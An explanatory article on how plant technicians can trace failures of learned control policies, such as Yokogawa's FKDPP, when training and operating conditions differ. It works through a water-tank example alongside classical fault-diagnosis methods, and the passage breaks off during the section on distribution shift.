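# Diagnosing learned controllers that fail under changed conditions when plant technicians cannot read the model

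## The plant, the learned controller and the technician

Process plants, which make chemicals, fuels, paper or clean water more or less continuously, depend on automatic controllers. A controller takes readings from instruments and adjusts valves, pumps and heaters to keep a level, temperature or pressure where the plant needs it. For about a century, most of these controllers have applied short formulas that an engineer could write on a card. In the 2020s, a few plants began controlling some of their valves with a *learned control policy*, a function, usually a neural network, that engineers have trained to turn observations of a plant or robot into control actions. An observation is whatever the policy receives at one moment, such as sensor readings or camera images. The policy's response depends on its weights, the numbers set during training, which may run to thousands or billions.

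Maintenance work is based on the concept of a *fault*, a component's departure from its own specification, such as a worn bearing, a drifting sensor or a stuck valve. A *failure* is any case in which the system does not do its job, whether or not a component has a fault. When conditions differ from those in training, a learned policy can produce a failure even though every part of the plant is in order and every weight still has its original value. A badly tuned conventional controller can do this too, but a technician can open its settings and see why. A learned policy has no diagram or rule that a technician can follow from the input reading to the resulting action.

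### A tank and its control loop

The example plant is a water tank that supplies a downstream process. The process draws water at a rate d, the demand, which is normally 10 litres per minute. An electric pump refills the tank, and the inflow is k times the pump voltage u, with k = 2 litres per minute per volt. The operators want the level at 200 cm, the *setpoint*. A low alarm sounds if the level falls to 180 cm, 20 cm below the setpoint.

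The controller receives the level and calculates the error e, the setpoint minus the level, in centimetres. It uses the error to compute a voltage for the pump. The pump then changes the level, which the controller receives as its next reading. Engineers call this a *closed loop*. At 5 volts the pump delivers 2 × 5 = 10 litres per minute, which matches the demand, so the level stays constant. The controller therefore has to find this voltage and move away from it temporarily when something disturbs the tank.

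The usual tool for this is a PI controller, short for proportional-integral:

u = Kp × e + Ki × (the sum of e over time)

An engineer chooses the two gains, Kp and Ki. The proportional part responds to the current error. With Kp at 0.05 volts per centimetre, this part alone would give the pump its 5 volts only when the error is 100 cm, so the tank would settle half empty with the alarm sounding. The integral part corrects this by adding up the error over time. With Ki at 0.005, an error of 10 cm that lasts ten minutes adds half a volt. The sum stops changing only when the error is zero, and by then it supplies the whole 5 volts. The PI controller needs no measurement of the demand and no value for k. Many plants add a third, derivative term, which responds to how fast the error is changing. The result is called PID control.

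In ordinary plant work, reading a controller roughly means being able to check its output by hand. A technician who doubts a PI controller can look up two gains, the error and its running sum, and work out the output with a pocket calculator.

### The distributed control system

A real plant has hundreds or thousands of such loops. A *distributed control system* (DCS) is the network of industrial computers that runs them and brings their readings to a control room. The brochure *CENTUM VP* describes the main DCS of Yokogawa, a Japanese automation company. Its system diagram shows field control stations wired to thermometers and flow meters, operator stations with screens, and separate safety stations. The field control stations compute the loops. The safety equipment works regardless of what the controllers are doing. It includes emergency shutdown equipment and interlocks, which block an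 action unless certain conditions hold.

The *trend display*, a chart of chosen readings against time, is the most important part of the DCS for diagnosis. On the tank's trend display, a technician would see level, setpoint, demand and pump voltage as four lines. Yokogawa (2015) improved the real-time trend function in one release of CENTUM VP and added a function for passing alarm information to the next shift's operators. Most of what a technician knows about the hour before a call comes from the trends and the alarm information.

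Some plants add *advanced process control* (APC) on top of the PID loops. APC uses a mathematical model to predict how the process will respond and sends setpoints to the loops. Yokogawa (2022) says in the notes to a press release that PID copes poorly with several disturbances at once or with frequent changes of target, and that APC copes poorly with rapid vaporisation, large changes in material composition and changes in machinery. In those cases operators take over by hand. Yokogawa sells an alternative, so it has a reason to emphasise these limits, but its customers describe the same problems.

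### How engineers train a policy

One way to train a policy is *reinforcement learning*, or scored trial and error. To use it for the tank, engineers write a simulator, a program that computes the next level from the present level, the inflow and the demand. The policy receives a level, a setpoint and a demand, and returns a voltage. The simulator moves the tank forward by a few seconds, and a reward formula scores the result, perhaps by deducting the square of the error and a small penalty for electricity use. A training program then shifts the weights slightly towards actions that scored better. Early in training, the voltages are close to random and would make a real tank overflow, which is one reason to use a simulator. After enough rounds, the scores stop improving.

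The policy learns about the pump only from the simulator. If the programmers set k = 2 there, the policy fits a pump with k = 2. The *training range* is the set of conditions that the simulator or the data cover.

The other common training method is *imitation*. Engineers record what skilled people did, as pairs of observation and action, and adjust the weights until the policy's outputs match the recorded actions. This needs neither a reward formula nor a simulator. The training range is limited to the conditions the demonstrators met, so if a careful crew never lets the level fall below 190 cm, the recordings contain no examples of how to recover from 170 cm.

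Engineers usually freeze the policy's weights when training ends, so the same observation always gives the same action unless the designers built in randomness. A continually learning controller keeps adjusting its weights from plant data. This could let it follow a slowly changing plant, but it makes it harder to investigate a failure later, because the weights in use at the time may be lost unless someone saved them.

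The policy in the tank example is frozen, and it behaves like this formula:

u = d/2 + 0.05e

In normal operation d is 10 and e is 0, so the voltage is 5 and the level stays at 200 cm. With this formula, inflow exceeds demand by 2 × (d/2 + 0.05e) − d = 0.1e. If someone draws off extra water and the level drops to 190 cm, the error is 10, the voltage rises to 5.5 and the inflow to 11 litres per minute. The tank then gains 1 litre per minute at first, and the gain shrinks as the level returns to 200 cm. If demand rises to 12, the policy goes to 6 volts at once and the level does not move. A PI controller without a demand reading could respond only after the level had dropped. The policy therefore works well for the pump it was trained on, but the 2 it divides by is that pump's k, fixed in training, and the formula has no running sum of errors to correct for a wrong value.

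The formula stands in for a network that nobody on site can write out. It lets a reader check arithmetic that the technician cannot.

### Where such policies run

The best-documented case in a chemical plant is a distillation column in Yokkaichi, Japan, which separates butadiene, a raw material for synthetic rubber, from substances with similar boiling points. The plant belonged to JSR Corporation at the time of the first trial and now belongs to ENEOS Materials. Two valves had to hold the liquid level in the column steady and use as much waste heat as possible, despite disturbances from changes in the weather. According to the staff interviewed in Yokogawa's *"A world's first" is now routine*, operators set the valves by hand because the plant had tried and failed to automate them with its distributed control system (DCS) and with advanced process control (APC).

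The policy came from an algorithm called Factorial Kernel Dynamic Policy Programming (FKDPP), which Yokogawa developed with the Nara Institute of Science and Technology in 2018. Yokogawa tested it in 2019 on a training rig of three water tanks, where it had to control the level in the lowest tank, and in 2020 on a simulator of a whole plant. The name indicates a kernel method, which compares the present observation with stored sample points and adds up weighted contributions from each. Yokogawa never describes it as a neural network. Its behaviour also depends on numbers fitted by training, so technicians probably have similar difficulty reading it, but results about reading neural networks do not necessarily apply to it.

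At Yokkaichi, the engineers built a simulator from the plant's design information and trained the policy in it. They checked the policy against past operating data, including how it would have acted when problems occurred. They then checked it against live data and asked, among other things, whether veteran operators were satisfied with its instructions. For a time, operators typed its valve settings into the DCS. The policy then took direct control for 35 days, from 17 January to 21 February 2022, with the existing interlocks in place and a planned response in case the AI malfunctioned. Yokogawa and JSR reported that the product met its specifications throughout and that people basically only had to monitor.

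A new version of the policy took over in April 2022 after a maintenance shutdown, and Yokogawa (2023) announced formal adoption the following March. Yokogawa reports a 40 percent saving in steam, and in the same customer interview the plant staff put the policy's reliability at "100%". Both are company figures from one site. The staff's remark that they can return to the current model if the next one does not work is more useful for diagnosis, because it suggests that the site runs frozen versions and swaps them.

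The second site, the Fadhili gas plant run by the Saudi oil company Aramco, is much larger. Yokogawa announced "multiple autonomous control AI agents" there on 28 October 2025. The agents work in the acid gas removal unit, where a liquid called amine strips unwanted gases out of natural gas. Engineer Live's *Autonomous control has reached a new milestone at Aramco’s Fadhili gas plant* describes a rollout in three phases: training and testing in a detailed simulator, stepwise introduction in parts of the unit, and connection to the plant's DCS with the safety functions intact. The company's preliminary figures are reductions of 10 to 15 percent in amine and steam use and about 5 percent in electricity use. The article also says the algorithm works "without predefined models". Even if that is true of the algorithm, it can mislead readers about the project, because the training simulator is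 itself a model of the plant, and its errors can pass into the policy.

Until recently each of these was a special project. Yokogawa's *「AI制御」に対応し「AI推定」機能を搭載した「CENTUM R7.02」を開発・発売* (2026) announces that AI functions are a standard part of CENTUM R7.02, on sale from 19 November 2026. Le Fil IA's *L'IA de conduite de Yokogawa devient une fonction standard de CENTUM* (2026) adds that the policy is a block in the field control station and that the operator follows it from the usual console, like a PID loop. AI agents wrote and published that article without a human reading it first. If it is right, a technician may soon see a learned policy on a screen that looks the same as any other controller's.

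It is still unclear how well these policies handle conditions outside their training, and the vendor's wording is cautious. Yokogawa (2025) defines autonomous control AI as a system that responds to "unexperienced situations to a certain extent", and the 2022 and 2023 releases include the same qualification. Engineer Live omits it and describes the agents as adapting to scenarios outside their training.

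Many industrial AI products do not control valves directly. Yokogawa distinguishes AI that sets the valve or pump itself, AI that enters setpoints for conventional loops, and AI that only proposes setpoints to a person. In the tank, these would be a policy that outputs 5 volts, one that changes the target from 200 to 195 cm and leaves the voltage to a PI controller, and one that displays a suggestion to try 195 cm. The German chemicals company Evonik uses models to advise its operators, who review the advice. Emerson (2026), an American automation company, has released five AI agents for power and water plants that monitor the plant and recommend actions, while the operators keep command. An operator may notice a bad recommendation before acting on it, whereas with direct control the first sign of a bad decision may be a change in the tank level.

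Mitsubishi Heavy Industries' *MHI-MS Develops World's First AI-Based Corrugated Board Warp Control System* (2026) describes a unit for cardboard machines that predicts the best machine settings for each type of paper from accumulated data on moisture, temperature and warping. Skilled operators used to find those settings by experience, and the company gives their retirement as one reason for the product. A plant that buys such a unit because its skilled operators are retiring may have few people left who can tell whether a prediction looks odd.

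Factory robots are the other main setting. A *vision-language-action (VLA) policy* takes camera images and a written instruction, such as "put the bracket in the left tray", and outputs arm and gripper movements. Developers typically start from a model trained on large collections of images and text, then train it further by imitation, often on recordings of a person steering the robot remotely. These policies commonly have billions of weights. Their observations are harder to chart than a tank's because a camera image contains hundreds of thousands of numbers, too many for a trend display to plot usefully. But a person can watch a video of a robot dropping a bracket and describe what happened, which is harder with a distillation column. Most research on written failure explanations uses such robots, and little of it uses process plants.

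### What "cannot read the model" means

People use this phrase for three different situations, and each needs a different remedy.

The vendor may withhold the model. Yokogawa (2023) sells FKDPP for its edge controllers (small industrial computers that sit close to the machine) as packaged software with optional consulting and training, and buyers of packaged software often cannot see inside it. Yokogawa's *AI Control Learning Service* gives customers an environment for working on their own AI control, where they can presumably see much more. Access varies by contract, so a plant that wants it can negotiate for it before buying.

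In other cases, the technician may be able to see all the numbers but not interpret them. A network large enough for the tank might have three inputs (level, setpoint and demand), two layers of 64 units and one output. Its 4,481 weights would fit on a few dozen printed pages, but none of them is the pump's k. The effect of dividing demand by 2 is spread across all the weights, so a technician could read every page without finding it. A contract clause doesn't help here, because diagnosis requires tools that run the policy or analyse its internal activity, and how well such tools work is largely a research question.

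Lastly, the technician may lack the training or the time. A specialist with the weights, the simulator and a free week could learn much about the tank's policy, for instance by feeding it a thousand combinations of level and demand and plotting the voltages. In this small case the specialist might even recover the formula. The technician on the night shift has to respond to an alarm while looking after other loops, and has perhaps half an hour. Training, staffing, a specialist on call or a tool that does the specialist's work quickly would all help.

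The three difficulties can overlap, and fixing one may only reveal another. Yokogawa lists "explainable operation" among the benefits of FKDPP, but its account of the trial does not describe the explanations or identify anyone who has used one to find the cause of a failure. It is therefore hard to tell which of the three difficulties the feature is meant to address.

### What the technician sees and may do

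An operator runs the plant from the console, and a technician comes when something is wrong. At the tank, the technician would find the trend display, the alarm list, the policy's present output and a light or label showing that the policy is in control. The technician can also inspect the equipment directly, by dipping the tank to check the level sensor, putting a meter on the pump's terminals or timing how long the pump takes to fill a bucket. Technicians normally may not change the weights or retrain the policy, because that is the job of the vendor or a central engineering team.

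The most powerful action plant staff can take is to remove the policy from service and switch the loop to a *fallback controller*, meaning a conventional controller or manual operation. The staff at Yokkaichi said they had no worries about the AI because they could stop it and return to normal DCS operation. For those two valves, though, normal operation had meant an operator setting them by hand, because nothing else had worked. Manual fallback requires labour from the first minute and depends on people who still have the skill to do it.

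Deciding when to use it is also hard. During the 35-day trial, operators phoned a member of the production team several times to ask whether they could stop the AI. Yokogawa quotes the staff as explaining that the operators were nervous because it "could do things with the valves that they had not thought of". The moves were apparently sound, and the operators later grew comfortable with them. But right and wrong moves can look equally strange on a trend display for some time, and a crew that has learned to trust strange moves that proved right may wait too long to respond to a wrong one.

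In normal operation, nobody has a reason to call for help. The display shows a level of 200 cm, a demand of 10 litres per minute and 5 volts at the pump. All 5 volts come from the demand reading and none from the error. Someone who can read the formula sees this immediately, but the display does not show it.

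## How faults are traced backward from symptom to cause

Plants had ways of tracing faults long before they used learned policies. These methods are easiest to follow on the tank with a PI controller running the pump. Suppose the pump has worn over some months, so that each volt now moves 1.6 litres of water per minute instead of 2. The controller has raised the voltage to compensate, so the level is still 200 cm and no alarm has sounded. The only sign of trouble is on the trend display, where the pump voltage has risen from 5 V to 6.25 V. Someone on the shift asks a technician to find out why.

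### Chaining forward and backward

Much of what the technician knows about the tank fits into if-then rules:

1. IF the pump delivers less than 2 litres per minute per volt, THEN the voltage settles above 5 V.
2. IF more than 10 litres per minute leaves the tank, THEN the voltage settles above 5 V.
3. IF the process draws more than usual OR the tank leaks, THEN more than 10 litres per minute leaves the tank.
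4. IF the pump's impeller is worn OR its inlet strainer is clogged, THEN the pump delivers less than 2 litres per minute per volt.

*Forward chaining* starts from a known condition and applies the rules to find its consequences. If the strainer is clogged, the technician can infer a weak pump from rule 4 and then a high voltage from rule 1. *Backward chaining* starts from a symptom and finds the conditions that could produce it, then the possible causes of each condition, and so on until a test confirms one. If the voltage is high, the technician starts with rules 1 and 2 and works back to four possible causes: a worn impeller, a clogged strainer, a higher draw and a leak.

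Greg Stanley and Associates' *Rule-Based Approaches and Implementation* describes software that works through the rules and fetches a reading or prompts the operator when a rule requires a fact. Forward chaining can also diagnose faults if engineers reverse the rules, putting the symptoms after IF and the fault after THEN.

Backward chaining identifies possible causes but does not prove which one is responsible. Under Rule 1, a weak pump always raises the voltage, but a raised voltage may have another cause. *A review of process fault detection and diagnosis Part II* (Venkatasubramanian, Rengaswamy and Kavuri, 2003) classes this reasoning as abduction, which goes from an observation to a hypothesis that would explain it, and notes that it can return more than one answer. The technician therefore needs tests to distinguish between the possible causes.

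### The tank, question by question

The four rules don't cover the instruments, the wiring or the controller, any of which could also be at fault. *Diagnosing Feedback Control Problems*, a text for technicians, says that in a feedback loop "everything affects everything else", so it recommends checking the input and output of each step. For the tank, these checks amount to six questions.

| Question | Reading | Branch it closes |
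|---|---|---|
| Is the level really steady? | A dipstick gives 200 cm, and 200 cm again 20 minutes later | Drifting level sensor |
| Does the controller compute the right voltage? | Error 0, running sum 1,250 cm-minutes; 0.005 × 1,250 = 6.25 V | Controller |
| Does that voltage reach the pump? | A meter on the terminals shows 6.25 V | Wiring and power supply |
| Is the process drawing more water? | The demand reading is 10 litres per minute, and a second meter downstream agrees | Higher demand, faulty demand meter |
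| Is water escaping? | The floor and the drain are dry | Leak |
| Does the pump deliver 2 litres per minute per volt? | At 6.25 V, a 10-litre bucket fills in 60 seconds | None: this is the cause |

The first check matters because a sensor that drifted downward would make the controller pump in too much water. The display would still show 200 cm while the real level rose, and the second dip would reveal the difference.

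For the bucket test, the technician switches the pump to manual and holds it at 6.25 V so that the controller can't raise the voltage as the diverted water lowers the tank level. At that voltage, a healthy pump delivers 12.5 litres per minute and fills the bucket in 48 seconds. This pump takes 60 seconds, so it delivers 10 litres per minute, which is 1.6 litres per minute per volt instead of the healthy 2. The technician now knows to take the pump out of service, and opening the strainer would show whether the cause is a clog or a worn impeller.

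### Fault trees and signed graphs

A *fault tree* sets out this kind of reasoning in advance for one event that the plant wants to avoid. Bell Telephone Laboratories developed the method in 1961. An analyst writes the event at the top and asks what could cause it, joining the causes with OR if any one of them is enough and with AND if they must occur together. The analyst then does the same for each cause until reaching events that need no further explanation.

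For the tank, the top event could be that it runs dry without warning. This requires a loss of inflow AND a dead low-level alarm, and the inflow can stop because the pump fails OR because its power does. The tree therefore has two *minimal cut sets*, combinations of basic events that cause the top event but would not if any one event were removed: pump failure with a dead alarm, and power failure with a dead alarm. An analyst with failure rates can also calculate a risk. If the pump fails in one month out of 100 and the alarm is dead in one month out of 50, independently, the first combination occurs in about one month out of 5,000.

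A fault tree does not detect faults by itself. Venkatasubramanian and colleagues describe how Ulerich and Powers made one usable for diagnosis in 1988 by pairing each basic event with the live reading that would verify it. There is no formal way to check a tree's accuracy, so a cause its builder overlooked stays missing.

A *signed directed graph* shows the connections among all the variables, whatever the event. Each node stands for one variable's deviation from its steady value. An arrow runs from cause to effect, with a plus sign if the two move in the same direction and a minus sign if they move in opposite directions. In the tank, plus arrows run from voltage to inflow, from pump strength to inflow and from inflow to level. A minus arrow runs from demand to level. Another minus arrow runs from level back to voltage, because the controller lowers the voltage when the level rises.

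Iri and colleagues first used such graphs for diagnosis in 1979. They marked each variable as high, normal or low, discarded the normal ones and kept only the arrows whose signs agreed with the readings. The possible causes were the nodes, or closed groups of nodes, that no remaining arrow entered. If the tank is in manual at 5 V and the pump weakens, the level falls while voltage and demand stay normal, and the search leads back through low inflow to the pump. Technicians can do this without knowing the size of the tank or the value of k.

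### Diagnosis as a test of consistency

*Model-Based Reasoning* (Davis and Hamscher, 1988) begins with the idea that knowing how something was supposed to work helps in finding out why it stopped working. In *model-based diagnosis*, engineers describe how each component behaves when it works properly, and a program uses those descriptions to predict the instrument readings. The search for the fault begins when the actual readings differ from the predicted ones.

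Reiter (1987), in *A Theory of Diagnosis from First Principles*, gave this an exact form. A system has a finite list of components and a description, SD, written as logical sentences. A typical sentence states that if a component is not abnormal, its output has a certain relation to its input. The observations, OBS, are further sentences, and AB(c) means "component c is abnormal". A diagnosis is a minimal set Δ of components for which the following can all be true together:

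SD, OBS, AB(c) for every c in Δ, and not-AB(c) for every other component

"Minimal" means that no smaller part of the set would explain the readings. Reiter's example is a circuit of five logic gates that adds three binary digits. It receives 1, 0 and 1, and both of its output digits are wrong. The three minimal diagnoses are one particular gate alone and two different pairs of gates. The pairs are minimal even though a single gate could explain the readings, because neither gate in a pair explains them alone.

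Checking every possible set would take too long in a large system, so Reiter uses *conflict sets*, groups of components that cannot all be healthy given the observations. A diagnosis must include at least one member of every conflict set and no unnecessary components. In the tank, a healthy pump with 6.25 V at its terminals delivers 12.5 litres per minute. If the tank is sound and demand is 10, the tank should gain 2.5 litres per minute, but the level reading does not move. The pump, the tank, the demand meter and the level sensor therefore form a conflict set, and before further tests each of them alone is a diagnosis. The bucket test adds a second conflict set containing only the pump, which leaves the pump as the only diagnosis. The controller is in neither set because 6.25 V matches its formula.

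Reiter also proves that if the observations are consistent with every component working, the only diagnosis is the empty set. This is sensible for a circuit, but it means the method identifies no cause when a plant fails even though all its parts work.

### Following the plant or matching a pattern

Diagnostic searches also differ in what they compare the plant with. Venkatasubramanian and colleagues, following the engineer Jens Rasmussen, call a search *topographic* if it compares the plant with normal operation, part by part, and locates the fault where the two differ. The trace in the table is mostly topographic. A topographic search requires no assumptions about how things break, so it can find a fault that nobody has met before, or two at once. But it often leaves too many suspect parts to be much use.

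A *symptomatic* search compares the readings with a library of known abnormal patterns. An operator who has seen three pumps wear out may notice a steady level and a creeping voltage and identify the pump as the cause within seconds. This method takes little effort, but it requires that someone has already recorded the pattern, and new faults or combinations of faults may match nothing in the library.

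One common symptomatic method is to assume a fault, simulate it and compare the result with the plant. With k = 1.6, the simulated voltage settles at 10 ÷ 1.6 = 6.25 V, which matches the plant. But with a healthy pump and a tank that leaks 2.5 litres per minute, the voltage also settles at 12.5 ÷ 2 = 6.25 V. If the tank were leaking, the experienced operator would be wrong, and the simulation would not distinguish the two faults.

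Venkatasubramanian, Rengaswamy and colleagues, in *A review of process fault detection and diagnosis Part I*, describe a trade-off between *completeness* (the true cause is among the candidates) and *resolution* (there are few candidates). They use "fault" for the abnormal reading and "root cause", "malfunction" or "failure" for the underlying problem, such as a broken pump, so the terms need care when comparing sources. In a test on a simulated chemical process reported in *OperAItor* (2026), all three diagnostic approaches placed a true fault among their top three candidates in all 20 scenarios. Most of the wrong first choices came from faults that look alike early on, such as a restricted vent and a biased pressure sensor. A technician can work with a list of three candidates if there is a test to tell them apart.

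### What a backward trace needs

For a trace to end in a confirmed cause, the technician needs four things:

1. **A list of components.** For the tank, these are the level sensor, the demand meter, the controller, the wiring, the pump and the tank itself.
2. **A statement of correct behaviour for each component.** The pump delivers 2 litres per minute per volt, and the controller's output follows from its formula and two gains.
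3. **Faults that are departures from those statements.** A pump that delivers 1.6 litres per minute per volt is one.
4. **Tests that tell the candidates apart.** The trend display cannot separate a weak pump from a small leak, but a bucket can.

The second requirement takes the most work in ordinary plants, and it is the first to cause trouble with a learned policy, because nobody has such a statement for one. Davis and Hamscher concluded that reasoning from a model was fairly well understood, but that creating models of complex devices and choosing the right one for a task were not. A year earlier, in *Issues in Model Based Troubleshooting*, Hamscher and Davis (1987) had counted simple, static devices as solved and placed the difficulties with devices that change over time, are complicated, or fail in ways the program does not consider. A chemical plant can do all three. In the early 2000s,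 Venkatasubramanian still listed the lack of adequate models among the obstacles in *Abnormal Events Management in Complex Process Plants*.

### Faults that feedback hides

The worn pump went unnoticed for months because the controller compensated for it, and the same compensation can cause a diagnostic program to give the wrong answer. With the PI controller running, the basic signed-graph search discards the level because it is normal. The only path back from the voltage to the pump ran through the level, so the high voltage now has no arrow leading into it. The search therefore identifies the controller as the fault, although it is working correctly. In 1988, Oyeleye and Kramer proposed adding arrows that bypass the variables a loop holds steady. In the tank, a minus arrow would run directly from pump strength to voltage.

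Another answer is to treat each loop as a unit and assess how well it is working. Finch and Kramer classed loops as functional, stressed, uncontrolled or saturated. The tank's loop would presumably count as stressed, since it still holds the level but with unusually high control effort. If the pump's supply is limited to 10 V, the loop will saturate once k falls below 1, and the level will fall and the alarm will sound only after that.

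Feedback delays detection in other systems as well. *OperAItor*'s monitor confirmed a gradually failing hydrogen pressure valve only after 8.5 minutes, when the pressure had moved far enough from normal. *Formally expressing the semantics of observer-based fault detection software* (2013) explains that feedback reduces a fault's visible effect. In its experiments on a model helicopter with a conventional controller, the detectors nevertheless found all three introduced faults. They used the controller's commands as well as the sensor outputs. In the tank, this means watching the voltage as well as the level.

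Monitoring the voltage also causes false alarms. If demand rises to 12.5 litres per minute, a healthy pump also needs 6.25 V. *Distributed dynamic modeling and monitoring for large-scale industrial processes under closed-loop control* (2018) criticises earlier monitoring methods for confusing faults with such ordinary changes. It proposes splitting the plant into subsystems and tracking both how the variables change over time and how they relate when steady.

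Technicians can also disturb the loop on purpose. If they raise the tank's setpoint by 10 cm, the proportional part of the controller immediately adds half a volt. A healthy pump on a leaking tank then delivers 1 extra litre per minute, while a worn pump on a sound tank delivers only 0.8, so two faults with the same steady voltage respond differently. *Online input design for discrimination of linear models using concave minimization* (2024) describes a method for calculating such test signals so that they disturb the system as little as possible. In a simulated feedback system, the method could identify the right model after 400 time steps from candidates whose varying parameters lay within about 2 percent of each other. A real plant has noise and drift that a simulation may leave out, and its operators have to agree to the disturbance.

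In *Enhancing Fault Isolation Through Nonlinear Controller Design* (2007), Ohran, Mhaskar and colleagues choose the control law so that particular faults leave distinguishable traces in the data. This method needs no record of past faults, but it requires planning for diagnosis before the controller is installed.

### Missing rules and false candidates

Engineers can write a first set of rules fairly quickly, but most of the work comes later. Venkatasubramanian notes that rule-based systems are valid only for the process they were built for, and Greg Stanley and Associates warn that adding a fault or symptom means re-examining practically every rule to make sure each diagnosis is still unique. If the tank gains a standby pump, for example, the rule linking a worn impeller to a high voltage is no longer safe, because the other pump may be running. It is also hard to tell whether a rule base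 is complete, and the program contains no model of the physics to fall back on when a condition arises that nobody foresaw.

Thresholds are another weak point. If a rule tells the technician to suspect the pump above 6 V, small measurement errors can switch the diagnosis on and off at k = 1.67, where the voltage is very close to 6 V. Greg Stanley and Associates recommend methods that combine evidence or use probabilities, so that a borderline reading is only weak evidence for or against a fault. To make rule bases easier to maintain, they attach faults and symptoms to types of equipment, such as valves and sensors, so that engineers can find duplicates and gaps more easily. They also prefer cause-and-effect diagrams to long lists of rules.

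Model-based diagnosis was partly a response to the same problem. MIT's *Model Based Reasoning* (2006), a set of lecture slides, lists among its advantages that a new device needs no new rules and that diagnosis comes "free" with a design description, though this requires already having the description. The slides advise against the method for intermittent faults, which are too hard to infer from a model, and for devices small enough that engineers can list every fault with its symptoms.

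Qualitative graphs need less information but produce false candidates. For example, if the pump weakens while demand falls, the first change lowers the level and the second raises it. Signs alone don't determine which effect is larger, so the program has to consider a low, normal and high level, and some of the resulting combinations are physically impossible. Venkatasubramanian and colleagues call these *spurious solutions* and regard them as the main disadvantage of qualitative models.

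Researchers have reduced this ambiguity by adding equations that carry no new numerical information but restrict the possible signs. In the tank, combining the pump and tank equations gives k × u = d whenever the level is steady and nothing leaks. A high voltage with normal demand then requires a low k, whether or not the inflow has changed. Others replaced high, normal and low with five ranges, or used maintenance schedules or rough comparisons of size such as "negligible compared with". But only actual quantities remove the ambiguity completely, and qualitative methods exist largely because those quantities are often unavailable.

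Venkatasubramanian compared the main families of diagnostic methods on ten criteria and found that none met all ten. He and his colleagues built a hybrid, Dkit, which applies several methods to the same problem in a shared workspace and uses a scheduler to coordinate their conclusions. They demonstrated it in a study of a refinery cracking unit, and a consortium led by the automation company Honeywell adopted the framework for its development work.

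One of the ten criteria is an explanation facility. Venkatasubramanian wants a diagnostic system to explain how a fault began and spread, and why it proposed some candidates and not others, because operators will otherwise have little reason to trust it. The tank's trace meets this standard because every rejected branch comes with a reading that anyone on the shift can repeat. He says the numerical methods that compare a plant with its equations do not support such explanations.

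## What distribution shift is and how it breaks a policy

A *distribution shift* is a difference between the conditions a policy was trained on and those it later operates under. Training covers some conditions often, others rarely and many not at all. If the tank's simulator picks demands at random between 5 and 15 litres per minute, the policy trains often at around 12 but never at 18. A shift can also occur while the readings look normal. With a different pump on the tank, the same reading and the same voltage can lead to a different level.

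### Where a shift can enter

Xu and Tran (2025), in *Control Synthesis with Reinforcement Learning*, write the probability of a run as a product of its starting conditions, the controller's choices and the machine's responses. Their controller receives the true state of the machine. A plant controller receives only instrument readings, so the version below has an extra factor for the instruments:

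Pr(run) = ρ(s₀) × O(s₀, o₀) × π(o₀, a₀) × P(s₀, a₀, s₁) × O(s₁, o₁) × …

Here s is the true state of the plant, o is the observation, a is the action, and the subscripts count time steps. ρ(s₀) is the probability of starting in state s₀. O(s, o) is the probability that the instruments read o when the true state is s, and π(o, a) is the probability that the policy responds to o with a. P(s, a, s′) is the *transition probability*, the chance that action a in state s leads to state s′. The goal is in the reward, R(s, a), which scores each step and is not part of the product.

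| What shifts | Formula | Plant example | Tank example |
|---|---|---|---|
| The observations met, where p(o) is how often o occurs | p(o) now ≠ p(o) in training | A feedstock with a composition outside the simulated range | Demand rises to 18 litres per minute |
| The plant's response | P(s, a, s′) now ≠ P(s, a, s′) in training | A replaced pump or a fouled heat exchanger | k is 1.6 instead of 2 |
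| The meaning of a reading | O(s, o) now ≠ O(s, o) in training | A drifting meter | The flow meter reads 7.5 when demand is 10 |
| The goal | R(s, a) now ≠ R(s, a) in training | A customer asks for a purer product | Electricity becomes expensive in the evening, so the plant wants the tank full by then |

The same change can belong in different rows depending on the instruments. If an analyser measures the new feedstock, the policy receives unfamiliar numbers. If nothing measures it, the observations look normal but the process responds differently to the valves.

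The formula for the tank's policy, u = d/2 + 0.05e, describes the network only inside its training range. At a demand of 18, the network might continue the pattern and give 9 volts, or it might stay near the 7.5 volts it learned for a demand of 15. Policies trained on plant records have a similar problem. *HOFLON* (2025), which deals with process start-ups and changes of product grade, describes the main difficulty as judging combinations of state and action that never occurred in the records. If the training program overestimates how well an untried valve setting would work, the policy may learn to choose it. Several training methods counter this by keeping the policy close to the recorded actions.

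### Two tank cases that end at the same level

The level is steady when the inflow equals the true demand d. If m is the demand that the flow meter reports, this means

k × (m/2 + 0.05e) = d, so e = 20 × (d/k − m/2)

In normal operation d and m are both 10 and k is 2, so e is 0.

**Case A: a replacement pump.** The old pump is replaced with a smaller model that delivers 1.6 litres per minute per volt, as specified in its data sheet. At first the policy receives the same observation as before, a level of 200 cm and a demand of 10 litres per minute, so it gives 5 volts. The new pump delivers only 8 litres per minute at that voltage, so the tank loses 2 litres per minute. For each centimetre the level drops, the policy adds 0.05 volts, which increases this pump's flow by 0.08 litres per minute. The level therefore stops falling after 2 ÷ 0.08 = 25 cm, at 175 cm, with the voltage at 5 + 1.25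 = 6.25 V. If each centimetre of the tank holds 4 litres, the level passes the low alarm at 180 cm about 80 minutes after the new pump starts.

**Case B: a drifting flow meter.** The original pump is in place and k is 2, but the meter reads 7.5 litres per minute while the process draws 10. The policy starts from 3.75 V and the pump delivers 7.5 litres per minute, so the tank loses 2.5 litres per minute. Each centimetre the level falls now increases the pump's delivery by 0.1 litres per minute. The level again stops falling after 25 cm, at 175 cm, but the voltage is then 3.75 + 1.25 = 5 V, its usual value.

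The PI controller would have held 200 cm in both cases. Its running sum of errors would have made up for the weaker pump, as it did for the worn one, and the controller doesn't use the flow meter.

The same kind of lasting error occurs in fusion research. *Reinforcement learning for vertical position control on the EXL-50U spherical tokamak* (2026) describes how slow drifts, or differences between training and deployment, can leave the hot gas permanently off its target height even though the control loop is stable. The proposed remedy is to calculate a running sum of the error outside the policy and either give it to the policy as an extra observation or use it to correct the voltage. On the tank, such a correction would return the level to 200 cm in both cases, so it would also remove the low level that made someone call the technician.

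### Shift and fault

Case A is a shift without a fault, because every component meets its specification. The drifting meter in Case B is a fault that also causes a shift, because a reading of 7.5 no longer corresponds to the same condition as in training. A fault can also occur without a shift. A dead low-level alarm on the tank needs repair, but its signal is not an input to the policy, and the plant responds to the pump as before. Wear may not cause a shift either. If the simulator varied k between 1.4 and 2.2, a pump that has worn to 1.6 is faulty but still within the training range.

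A new meter fixes Case B. In Case A, replacing the pump with another of the same model won't change the result, so the plant has to fit a larger pump, correct the policy's output, or have the vendor retrain the policy.

### How a policy adds to the shift

The policy's choice appears at every time step in the formula for a run. A slightly wrong action leads to a slightly different state, and the next observation comes from that state. In Case A, the shift starts in the pump, but within an hour or so the policy is also receiving levels that may never have appeared in training.

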